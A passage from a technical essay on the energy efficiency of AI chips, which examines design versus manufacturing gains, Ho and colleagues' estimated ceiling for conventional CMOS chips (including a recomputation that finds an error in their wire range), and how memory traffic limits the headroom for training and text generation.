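| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 600× | about 2× | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

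In Bitcoin mining, most of the gain from better chip design came when miners switched to a new kind of chip. Later redesigns added little, because there are only so many sensible ways to lay out a fixed task in hardware. SIGARCH, the computer architects' professional group, gives the same explanation on its blog and adds that designs which gain by running more units in parallel depend on a growing supply of transistors.

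AI chips have since improved much more than the table would suggest. Dally attributes only a threefold gain to manufacturing, out of a 5,000-fold rise in speed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute more of the rise to manufacturing, since a finer process also fits more transistors into the same area, but a large part would still come from design, mainly from shorter number formats. Their neural-network data covered four years of image recognition and no language models. They expected gains from design in this young field to keep growing for a while and then level off. FP16 efficiency has stalled in recent GPUs, which looks like such a levelling, but FP8 efficiency doubled between the B200 and Rubin.

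*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that better chip design can still bring large gains. It models a specialised chip called Galileo in an old 12-nanometre process and finds that the chip could outperform both the A100 and the H100, which use newer processes. The article also estimates that moving a design from 12 to 3 nanometres would make a typical language model run at most 2.9 times as fast. Roughly a quarter of the language model's running time depends on memory bandwidth, which the estimate holds constant, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would bring less than a fourfold gain. Galileo exists only in simulation, and its advantage in speed may not carry over to FLOP/J, because the article's table shows circuits at 12 nanometres using 2.3 times the power of those at 5.

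In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) model the eight manufacturing generations after today's 3 nanometres. They estimate that for accelerators to keep improving at their past pace with present methods, chip area would have to grow at least 78-fold by the last of those generations, and manufacturing cost would rise at least 117-fold. They suggest making accelerators somewhat less specialised, so that several tasks can share the same circuits.

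Taalas's HC1 is an extreme test of specialisation because it runs only one model. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, is made on a 6-nanometre process, and produces over 17,000 tokens per second for one user in a 2.5-kilowatt server. Notebookcheck's *Taalas HC1* (2026) repeats the company's figure of 353 tokens per second for the B200 on the same model. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 is ten times as fast as a rival from Cerebras, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

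The 48-fold lead over the B200 is in speed for a single user, but GPUs are most efficient when they serve many users at once. Each token takes about two FLOP per weight, or 16 billion for this model, so 17,000 tokens per second amount to 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the 2.5-kilowatt server handled one user at a time, it would deliver 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP/J, about an eightieth of the B200's FP4 peak. A B200 working at 5% of its peak would be only four times as efficient as that. A server with several of the faster chips, each serving its own user, could therefore well be more efficient than the B200, but the published speeds are not enough to determine whether it is.

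HC1 can adjust the length of text it handles and accept small add-on sets of weights, but it can't run any model other than Llama 3.1 8B, which was already nineteen months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 such chips, and all of them would be obsolete when the model's successor arrived. Sze said at the National Academies workshop that designers often avoid building a model into hardware because weights and architectures differ so much from one model to the next.

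### Have GPUs run out of improvements?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on low-precision inference, thinks the list above is nearly exhausted. In his December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that GPUs have since relied on features that each provide a gain only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for copying blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

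His physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but improve data movement much less, so memory takes up an ever larger share of the chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, he says, but memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough. He also believes that research on number formats, including his own, has found the best arrangements for inference, and that any further change will trade memory use against computing efficiency. He expects some further gains from better memory and packaging, and from improvements to whole racks until 2026 or 2027.

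Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's summary, he points out that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use only about 20% of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He therefore argues that better software and hardware, designed together, could bring the next tenfold gain. He adds that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest clusters. His employer sells the kind of optimisation he recommends, but low utilisation is well known in the industry.

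Dettmers and Fu still disagreed a month later on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They could both be right, because Dettmers is talking about how much new chips can add, while Fu is talking about how much of existing chips' capacity goes unused.

Rubin is an early test of Dettmers's claim. It is no more efficient than the B200 at FP16, as he would predict, but it is more than twice as efficient at FP8 and FP4, two formats whose gains he lists as already used up. "No longer improve meaningfully" is therefore too strong for performance per watt, though this doesn't refute his statement about cost, since a chip can save energy and still be expensive. The evidence better supports his claim that the big steps don't repeat. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found the same pattern in Bitcoin chips, and the two halvings left below four bits should yield much less than the earlier ones.

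Fu's estimate of an order-of-magnitude gain should also be lowered. Raising training utilisation from 20% to 50% would yield 2.5 times as much work from the same chips and nearly the same gain per dollar. The energy saving would be smaller, because idle arithmetic units draw less power than busy ones.

Some of the idle time also comes from the limit Dettmers describes. When a model generates text, the chip must read all the weights for each new token. A B200 can read 8 terabytes per second, so it could read an 8-billion-weight model stored in FP8 about 1,000 times a second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be busy less than 1% of the time at that rate, however good the software. Serving many users with each read of the weights raises that share a great deal, but the chip must also store and fetch data for each user's conversation.

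## How is the ceiling for conventional chips calculated?

Dettmers and Fu argue from the chips and software that exist. Ho and colleagues instead asked how little energy one operation could need on a chip that still works the way present chips do. Their central answer is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at FP4, or about 0.2 fJ per operation. They get there by adding two energies:

energy per operation = transistor energy + wire energy

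transistor energy = energy per switch × switches per operation

wire energy = capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Nobody knows the best attainable value of any of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues give each one a range and combine the ranges in a simulation. They criticize earlier estimates for lacking error ranges, which makes them hard to check. In 2005, for example, Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10 billion FLOP/s per watt in 64-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA lists Rubin at 33 teraFLOPS in that format, or about 18 billion FLOP/s per watt at 1.8 kW. Without an error range, it is hard to tell whether Frank's estimate was wrong or the technology has since changed.

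### Transistor energy

A transistor stores a bit by holding charge behind an energy barrier. If the barrier were only as high as the Landauer limit, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues assume that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy. They give the Landauer limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the error is too small to matter here. Published minimums for ordinary switching run from 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules, and Ho and colleagues extend the top of that range to 10^-18 joules (1 aJ). Even that is far below the 30 to 50 aJ that Mamaluy and colleagues calculate for one switch of an advanced transistor today.

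For the number of switches, Ho and colleagues start from a published design for a 4-bit integer multiplier:

| Part | Number | Transistors in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gates | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| Full adders | 8 | 28 | 224 |
| Half adders | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Whole multiplier | | | 368 |

They round this down to 300, because designers can usually save a few transistors by laying out a circuit as a whole. Only about 10% of the transistors in a practical chip switch in a given clock cycle. This share, called the activity factor, brings the lower bound to 30 switches per operation.

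The upper bound of 3,000 assumes a tenfold overhead in control circuits and no saving from inactive transistors. The tenfold figure comes from the H100. Multiplying the chip's 80 billion transistors by its clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz and dividing by its FP16 speed gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these serve FP16 arithmetic, which leaves about 49,000. A 16-bit multiplier should need about 4,800 under the square rule, roughly a tenth as many.

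A multiply-accumulate also adds the product to a running total. For an 18-bit total, this takes another 18 full adders, or about 500 transistors. The multiplication and addition count as two FLOP, so the average is about 440 transistors per FLOP, well inside the range.

### Wire energy

Charging a wire to a voltage V and then discharging it turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance. The textbook formula for the energy stored in a charged wire is ½CV², but Ho and colleagues drop the half to count both charging and discharging.

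**Capacitance per length.** Wires on present chips have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre. According to Ho and colleagues' reading of the industry's roadmaps, this value did not change between 2007 and 2022, and the 2022 roadmap projects no fall over the following fifteen years. Each way of lowering it has a drawback. Narrower wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the candidate materials tend to be brittle. Moving the wires apart makes the chip larger, so signals have farther to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock rate. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold improvement, which gives a range of 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre.

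**Wire length.** They estimate the current average wire length per transistor from the H100's power. If all 700 watts went into charging wires at 1 volt, and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nm of wire. (The printed calculation uses 8 × 10^11 transistors, ten times too many, but the answer follows from the correct number.) That is five times the gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, which is 48 nm in a 3-nanometre process. They assume that this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The roadmap's projected pitch of 38 nm by 2037 therefore gives an upper bound of 190 nm. For the lower bound, they assume a gate about as wide as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal, 0.5 nm, and a transistor five times as wide as its gate. Applying the same ratio to that transistor's width gives 12.5 nm of wire.

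Two simplifications in the 240 nm figure offset each other. Today's supply voltage is nearer 0.7 volts than the 1 volt used in the calculation, which would double the length. But wires probably use about half of the power rather than all of it, which would halve the length again.

**Number of wires.** Each switch charges at least one wire, so the range is again 30 to 3,000.

The lowest voltage at which a transistor can in theory switch is 36 millivolts. At that voltage, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues think the necessary error correction would cancel the energy savings. Studies of real circuits find that energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts, because leakage dominates below that. Another group argues that at least 0.5 volts is needed in practice, with 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive enough current.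 Ho and colleagues use a lower bound of 0.1 volts, which is low enough to include the 0.2-volt results, and take their upper bound of 0.6 volts from the roadmap.

### Why the model leaves out leakage

Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their estimate after checking that it is small, even when summed across billions of transistors. The lowest leakage they find in the literature for fin-shaped transistors implies a total of 4 to 24 microwatts for a chip with 80 billion very small transistors at 0.1 volts. A chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s at 10^16 FLOP/J uses 10,000 microwatts for switching. At that speed, switching power falls to the level of leakage only at about 10^19 FLOP/J, the most optimistic end of the wire estimate. Ho and colleagues describe 10^14 FLOP/s as the H100's speed, but its FP16 rate is ten times as high, so leakage should matter even less than they calculate.

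### From the ranges to one number

The midpoints below are geometric means, which lie halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03–1 aJ | 0.17 aJ | 30–50 aJ |
| Switches per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 | – |
| Capacitance (pF/cm) | 0.2–2 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Wire length | 12.5–190 nm | 49 nm | about 240 nm |
| Wires per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 | – |
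| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 V | 0.24 V | about 0.7 V |

With these midpoints, the sum takes two lines:

transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 J × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 J

wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m × 4.9 × 10^-8 m × 300 × 0.06 V² ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 J

The total is about 1.1 × 10^-16 joules, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J. That is twice the published result.

The difference comes from the way the simulation treats uncertainty. Ho and colleagues use a Monte Carlo method, in which they draw a random value for each quantity, calculate the efficiency, and repeat this many times. Their draws are log-uniform, so a value between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. If one draw makes the transistor energy ten times its midpoint and the wire energy a tenth of its midpoint, the total is about five times what the midpoints give, because the larger term dominates the sum. Spread in the inputs therefore raises the typical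 energy and lowers the typical efficiency. With independent draws, it lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 1.75, to roughly 5.3 × 10^15.

Ho and colleagues also allow for correlations between the quantities, since a smaller transistor might need a different voltage. They choose the strength of the correlation at random and reverse its direction half the time. They call this ad hoc, but think ignoring correlations would make the estimate overconfident. Including them widens the spread of the wire energy, which presumably accounts for the remaining drop to 4.7 × 10^15.

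### An error in the printed wire range

Ho and colleagues give the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J. Their own parameters give a different answer:

| | Worst values | Best values |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Recomputed with V² | 2.4 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Recomputed with V | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

The printed range results only if the voltage isn't squared. The paper's discussion of leakage uses 10^19 for the optimistic end, which fits the squared formula.

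The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the main result. If the simulation had used V instead of V², the central estimate would have been roughly 2.4 × 10^15, half the published 4.7 × 10^15. Using V² gives about 5.3 × 10^15 before accounting for correlations, which is close to the published value.

### Headroom over the H100 and over newer chips

Dividing the FP4 ceiling by 16 gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at FP16, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way gives headroom of about 40- to 1,000-fold. About two-thirds of the results fall in that range if they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues round the range to "50 to 1000x".

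They also say there is a 50% chance that improvement will stop before it reaches 207-fold. That claim is stronger than the model supports, because the simulation describes only uncertainty about where the ceiling lies. Progress could stop well short of the ceiling if chips cost too much to develop or make.

Newer chips have used less of the headroom than one might expect. The table compares each chip with the ceiling at the same precision.

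| Chip and precision | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Chip (FLOP/J) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207× |
| H100, FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 415× |
| Blackwell Ultra, FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.07 × 10^13 | 440× |
| Rubin, FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 130× |
| Rubin, FP8 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 120× |
| Rubin, FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.94 × 10^13 | 240× |

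At FP4, Rubin's headroom is about 50- to 1,200-fold. This is larger than at FP16 because the square rule predicts a 16-fold gain from FP16 to FP4, but Rubin's speed rises only 8.75-fold. The commonly quoted "200-fold" therefore still holds for a 2026 chip at its fastest format, but partly by coincidence.

### How much would have to change

Today's values provide a rough test of the model. With 300 switches and 300 wires per operation, today's transistors would use 9 to 15 fJ and today's wires about 7 fJ, which gives 4.5 to 6.2 × 10^13 FLOP/J at FP4. This is two to three times Rubin's actual figure, and memory, links and control circuits could easily account for the gap. The test isn't fully independent, because the wire length comes from the H100's power, but it suggests that the model's structure is about right.

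Nearly all the headroom must then come from better components. The energy to charge one wire falls 127-fold between today's values and the midpoints. Lower voltage accounts for a factor of 8, shorter wires for 5 and lower capacitance for 3. The energy of one switch has to fall by a factor of 170 to 290.

The industry roadmap, as Ho and colleagues report it, projects much smaller improvements by 2037: 0.6 volts, a 38 nm gate pitch and no change in capacitance. With those values and 300 wires, the wires alone would limit efficiency to 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J at FP4, about 12 times Rubin's. Dally expects a similar gain, tenfold, though he uses a different method. The remaining factor of 20 depends on advances that aren't in the roadmap.

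An existing chip also shows that the model's most pessimistic estimate is too low. With every quantity at its worst value, the ceiling would be 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J, but a small NVIDIA test chip has already reached four times that efficiency. According to the chip's conference paper, running the language model BERT at four bits reduced accuracy by only 0.7%. The central estimate of the ceiling is 49 times the chip's record efficiency.

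### What counts as a conventional chip

The ceiling applies only to what Ho and colleagues define as a CMOS processor. Their definition allows new transistor shapes, such as the fin-shaped ones now in use, and excludes:

- analog computing, which represents numbers by continuous quantities
- optical links and devices that store information in electron spin
- reversible or adiabatic circuits, which recover most of the charge's energy instead of turning it into heat
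- in-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the data is stored
- engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotube wires.

The definition requires memory and logic to be separate, with data moving between them, but the model's wire term leaves out the energy used to move that data.

### Do short wires stand for all wires?

Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit and assume they are representative. They call this conservative, which is true in the sense that it can't make the upper bound too low, but it gives an optimistic estimate of what a chip could achieve.

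At the midpoint values, sending one bit along a centimetre of wire takes about 38 fJ, as much energy as 350 operations. Today it takes about 1 pJ, as much as roughly 20 FP4 operations on Rubin. Long wires would therefore use more energy relative to computation as chips approached the ceiling. Shrinking transistors shortens the wires between neighbouring transistors, but a wire that crosses the chip (nearly three centimetres on an H100) gets shorter only if the chip itself gets smaller.

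A designer can offset this by reusing each number more often. A 4-bit number that travels one centimetre would need to be used about 1,400 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the transport. Large matrix products allow a good deal of reuse, but *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (2026), a paper on 4-bit formats, cites many studies in which memory access and data movement use most of an accelerator's energy. The paper gives this as a limitation of its own comparison, which covers only arithmetic circuits, and the same limitation applies to the ceiling. Off-chip memory, which the model also omits, takes even more energy.

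### Can the voltage fall that far?

Voltage has the largest effect of the three wire properties because it is squared in the formula. Mamaluy and colleagues write that voltage scaling has effectively ceased, but the model's midpoint for voltage is about a third of today's level.

Commercial Bitcoin mining chips run at lower voltages. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* describes a 7-nanometre chip that runs at 355 millivolts. Intel connects 25 groups of these chips in series, so a supply of 8.875 volts divides evenly among the groups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner*, the chips run at 1.35 to 1.6 gigahertz, not much slower than an H100. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.355 volts cuts the energy of a wire by a factor of nearly four, and the model's eightfold saving would require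 another factor of two. But a mining engine has advantages that a GPU doesn't have to the same degree: it repeats one short calculation, needs very little memory and can tolerate an occasional wrong answer.

The 0.1-volt floor is harder to defend because of leakage. At room temperature, a transistor's current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at its gate. A swing of 0.1 volts therefore changes the current by a factor of 46 at most, while 0.2 volts allows a factor of about 2,000. If a clock cycle lasts twenty switching times and a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, leakage would use about four times as much energy as switching does at 0.1 volts, and a tenth as much as switching does at 0.2 volts. Ho and colleagues did not include this trade-off when they calculated leakage at 0.1 volts, though they do say that leakage is negligible only if the voltage stays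 high enough. Raising the floor to 0.2 volts lowers the hand-calculated ceiling by about a third, from 9.3 to 6.1 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

### Is leakage already larger than the model assumes?

Xue and Huang (2025), in *ReGate*, simulated four generations of chips modelled on Google's TPUs and a projected fifth. They found that static power, which a circuit draws whether or not it is switching, made up 30% to 72% of the energy the chips used while busy. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that found leakage of less than 2% in an earlier accelerator, and they calculate, using fin-shaped transistors, that the H100 leaks about a hundredth of a watt.

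Part of the gap exists because the model leaves out components, such as memory controllers and links between chips, that produced much of the static energy in Xue and Huang's simulation. The arrays that multiply matrices produced only about a tenth of it. Still, static power of a hundredth of a watt looks far too low for a real chip built for speed. If static power still made up 30% to 72% of the total at the ceiling, the 207-fold headroom would shrink to between 60- and 145-fold. Designers can recover some of the loss by cutting power to idle parts, which reduced energy use by 15.5% on average in the simulation.

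### How reliable must a switch be?

The lower end of the range for switching energy also looks too optimistic. By a common rule of thumb, heat carries charge over a barrier of energy E with probability e^(−E/kT). The lowest value, 3 × 10^-20 joules, is about 7 kT, which would mean about one error in every 1,400 switches. At the midpoint, 42 kT, a chip as large and fast as the H100 would make about ten errors per second.

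*Comments on "sub-KBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"* (Kish, 2016) gives 70 to 100 kT as the physical minimum for CMOS logic. At 70 kT, the same rule predicts one error in several thousand years. Using Kish's values for the energy per switch would lower the hand-calculated ceiling by 25% to 40%, which is small compared with the model's own factor-of-five spread.

### Does energy follow the square of the precision?

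The square rule determines the FP16 ceiling but doesn't affect the FP4 one. The rule describes the multiplier well, and *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) likewise treats the resources an integer multiplier needs as growing with the product of the two numbers' widths. It also proposes avoiding the rule by restricting weights to values that let the circuit replace multiplication with shifts and additions. The resources needed then grow with the sum of the widths, and at four bits the circuit needs about half as many as a multiplier. That saving fits easily within the range of 30 to 3,000 switches.

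The square rule overstates how much energy lower precision saves in a complete arithmetic unit. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) models the energy used by matrix-multiply units that run at the same speed but use different number formats. Moving from an 8-bit floating-point format to the 4-bit NVFP4 format cuts energy use by 45%, while the square rule predicts a 75% cut. The saving is almost the same for integer formats.

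If every halving of the bits saved only that much, an FP16 operation would take 3.3 times the energy of an FP4 one, instead of 16 times. The FP16 ceiling would rise to 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and the headroom over the H100 to about 1,000-fold. Both figures are probably too high, because the multiplier makes up more of the circuit at 16 bits, so the square rule should fit better there. Rubin's 240-fold headroom is a sounder figure than the H100's 207-fold because it is calculated at FP4, which avoids this problem.

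### Later estimates and uses

Later writers have mostly adopted the result without recalculating it. Davidson and colleagues use the 200-fold figure as the limit of the current paradigm before turning to the Landauer limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its maximum hardware efficiency on 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J at four bits. Its starting value, however, matches the H100's FP16 speed, so comparing the two overstates the room for improvement by a factor of up to 16. *GATE* allows for a hundredfold error in either direction.

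*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues, along with an earlier source, for a CMOS floor of around 100 fJ per operation, but Ho and colleagues' result is 0.2 fJ at FP4 and 3.4 fJ at FP16. Rubin already uses about 50 fJ per FP4 operation, so 100 fJ can't be a floor at that precision.

Mamaluy and colleagues disagree more substantially. They label the range from 1 to 100 fJ per operation "Beyond-Digital-CMOS", whereas Ho and colleagues' ceiling would let ordinary digital chips reach 3.4 fJ even at FP16. Mamaluy and colleagues' range is for whole systems and isn't tied to one precision. For 4-bit arithmetic alone, NVIDIA's test chip has already reached 10 fJ with conventional digital circuits.

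## What happens to the ceiling when memory is counted?

Ho and colleagues' ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J leaves out the energy used to fetch numbers from memory, which more efficient arithmetic would not reduce. Counting only arithmetic, Rubin has about 240-fold headroom at FP4. If reading main memory still took as much energy as it does now, the headroom would be about 20-fold for the large matrix products used in training and 1- to 2.3-fold for generating text at common batch sizes.

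### What it takes to move a number today

The main memory of an AI chip is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. Data moves from HBM through a large shared cache (L2) to a small memory next to the arithmetic units. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao et al., 2026) models the A100 with an energy for each of these steps. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli et al., 2026) uses two such values for the H100. Both papers rely on the same 2025 set of microbenchmarks, small test programs that each exercise one part of a chip.

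| Step | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| Reading a bit from memory next to the arithmetic units | 1.6 pJ | – |
| Reading a bit from the L2 cache | 4.7 pJ | – |
| Reading a bit from HBM, including its path across the GPU | 13.1 pJ | 11.7 pJ |
| Sending a bit to another GPU | 8 pJ | – |

The last value is less certain than the rest because it comes from a 2020 NVIDIA keynote. Ho and colleagues give 1 to 10 pJ for sending a bit off the chip.

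Published figures for memory energy differ partly because they cover different parts of the data's path. Of the A100's 13.1 pJ, Karfakis and colleagues assign 4.6 pJ to the memory and its link, and 8.5 pJ to the path inside the GPU. Ho and colleagues' figure of about 5 pJ is close to the first of these. Much higher values are also still in use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) quotes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ for a 64-bit DRAM access, or 20 to 40 pJ per bit, but these values date from the 45-nanometre era.

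Memory traffic uses energy even when it causes no delay, such as when a chip fetches its next numbers while multiplying the current ones. Some of the A100 runs that Karfakis and colleagues measured took nearly the same time but differed in energy by a factor of up to 6.6.

### How often must a chip reuse each weight?

At the ceiling, one operation takes about 0.21 fJ. Each use of a weight is a multiply-accumulate, or two operations, which takes 0.43 fJ. Reading a 4-bit weight at 5 pJ per bit takes 20 pJ, so

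20 pJ ÷ 0.43 fJ ≈ 47,000

The chip would have to use each weight about 47,000 times per read before the arithmetic took as much energy as reading the weight from memory. Rubin, which needs about 52 fJ per FP4 operation, reaches that point after about 190 uses.

The same reasoning gives a headroom for any amount of reuse:

memory energy per FLOP = bits per weight × energy per bit ÷ (2 × uses per read)

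headroom = (52 fJ + memory energy) ÷ (0.21 fJ + memory energy)

The 52 fJ figure is Rubin's maximum power divided by its peak speed. It already includes some memory energy, so the formula counts a little of that energy twice.

| Work | Uses per read | Memory energy per FLOP | Total today | Total with arithmetic at the ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1 conversation | 1 | 10,000 fJ | 10,050 fJ | 10,000 fJ | 1.0× |
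| Text, 64 conversations | 64 | 156 fJ | 208 fJ | 156 fJ | 1.3× |
| Text, 256 conversations | 256 | 39 fJ | 91 fJ | 39 fJ | 2.3× |
| Text, 1,024 conversations | 1,024 | 9.8 fJ | 61 fJ | 10 fJ | 6.1× |
| Training, 8,192 tokens at once | 8,192 | 2.4 fJ | 54 fJ | 2.7 fJ | 20× |
| Memory left out | – | 0 | 52 fJ | 0.21 fJ | 240× |

### Training

During training, a chip applies each weight to thousands of tokens at once. The training row assumes the chip multiplies two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, and its memory energy covers reading each matrix from HBM once. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests matrix products with about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Over that range, with the same weight matrix, the headroom runs from 9- to 26-fold.

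Their measurements on a B200 provide a check. In an FP8 product of the same size, run with the default software, moving data used 17.9% of the energy:

- reading from HBM: 3.8%
- reading from the L2 cache: 8.0%
- transfers between the B200's two pieces of silicon: 3.1%
- receiving the data at the processor blocks: 3.0%.

If everything except the HBM reads used no energy, the chip would be 26 times as efficient. If all four kinds of data movement kept using as much energy as they do now, the gain would be at most 5.6-fold. That figure is too low, because the lower voltage and capacitance that the ceiling assumes would also apply to wires elsewhere on the chip, cutting the energy of a wire of fixed length about 25-fold. Applying that saving to the three on-chip kinds of movement gives a total gain of about 21-fold, close to the 20-fold in the table.

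The training figure leaves out the energy for writing results back to memory. Writing each result once would lower the headroom to about 14-fold at four bits per result, or 8-fold at sixteen. Software can avoid some of these writes by passing results directly to the next step.

Better software can also increase data reuse inside the chip. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that works on wider blocks of the matrices, so the chip loads the same numbers less often. It cut the share of energy spent moving data to 12.6% and total energy by about 5.5%. A chip at its power limit can use such a saving to run at a higher clock speed, and their program ran 5% faster than NVIDIA's best alternative even though it took slightly more clock cycles.

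### Generating text

The chip must read the weights again for every token it generates, so it can reuse them only across the batch of conversations it serves together.

A chip needs a batch of roughly a few hundred conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. At FP16, the chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each conversation needs one operation per byte of weights, so about 295 conversations would use the arithmetic units fully. The same calculation for a B200 at FP4 gives about 280. Services that need quick replies often run smaller batches. ServeTheHome reports Micron's finding that the arithmetic speed of AI chips triples every two years while the bandwidth of HBM-type memory less than doubles, so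 the number of conversations needed will probably rise.

Many models also reuse weights less than their batch size suggests. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights. If each token used one expert in sixteen, a batch of 256 would use each expert's weights only 16 times on average, and the headroom would fall from 2.3-fold to about 1.1-fold.

The key-value cache is a harder problem. It holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, and the model reads it again for each new token. Patel and Singh explain that larger batches don't help because each conversation has its own cache. They put the cache of Llama 3 8B at 537 megabytes for 4,096 tokens stored at 16 bits. Even stored at four bits, it would take 5.4 millijoules per new token to read at 5 pJ per bit. Reading the model's weights takes only 0.6 millijoules per token when 256 conversations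 share them, and Rubin's arithmetic at peak efficiency takes 0.8. Bringing the arithmetic down to the ceiling would therefore save only about 12% of the total energy, a headroom of 1.1-fold. Newer models shrink the cache by sharing or compressing its entries, but conversations are also getting longer.

Small batches waste arithmetic too. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so a chip serving one conversation fills most of each block with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running Llama 3.1 8B could carry out up to 64 times as much matrix arithmetic as the model needed. The padding and the on-chip traffic it caused accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy that depends on activity.

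### From one switch to a whole system

Mamaluy and colleagues place the energy of a single transistor and that of a complete system on one scale:

| Level | Energy |
|---|---|
| One switch of a current transistor | 30–50 aJ |
| One digital multiply-accumulate, logic only | 0.1–5 pJ |
| One operation at system level | 10–100 pJ |

The low end of the range comes from a simulation of a gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel. The gate has a capacitance of about 64 attofarads, which gives roughly 31 aJ at 0.7 volts. The high end allows for unwanted capacitance around the gate.

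A multiply-accumulate takes 2,500 to 125,000 times as much energy as a single 40 aJ switch, mostly because it involves many transistors and wires. Precision accounts for much of the range, since a 32-bit multiplier is far larger than an 8-bit one. The comparison also pairs a current transistor with older multiply-accumulate figures, which Mamaluy and colleagues take from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz of Stanford. Rubin uses about 0.1 pJ per 4-bit multiply-accumulate for the entire chip, so the gap for present logic at four bits must be smaller than this range suggests.

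Data movement accounts for most of the difference between the energy of a multiply-accumulate and the energy the whole system uses to perform it. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that fetching one operand can take hundreds of picojoules, and they multiply by a further 1.1 to 1.5 to account for cooling, power delivery and idle equipment.

The energy spent on fetching data per operation depends on how often the data is reused. With Vartziotis and colleagues' values for the H100, reading a 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ. Including the arithmetic, the total is about 94 pJ per operation when the chip serves one conversation, 12 pJ when it serves eight at once and 0.8 pJ when it serves 300. The range of 10 to 100 pJ therefore fits text generation in small batches but is much too high for large matrix products at low precision. A forecast that starts from that range would count as future gains some that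 current chips already achieve through reuse.

### How far could the energy of memory fall?

Most of the energy HBM uses goes to moving data. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in running reasoning models, reports 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E, the generation used in the B200. In its model, opening a row of memory cells takes only 0.18 pJ per bit. Moving the bit takes another 0.2 pJ per millimetre, and each layer of the stack it passes through adds about 0.15 pJ. Ralph Wittig of AMD gave a similar total, about 3.5 pJ, at a Stanford panel in January 2026, and said that moving data could account for up to 90% of HBM's power.

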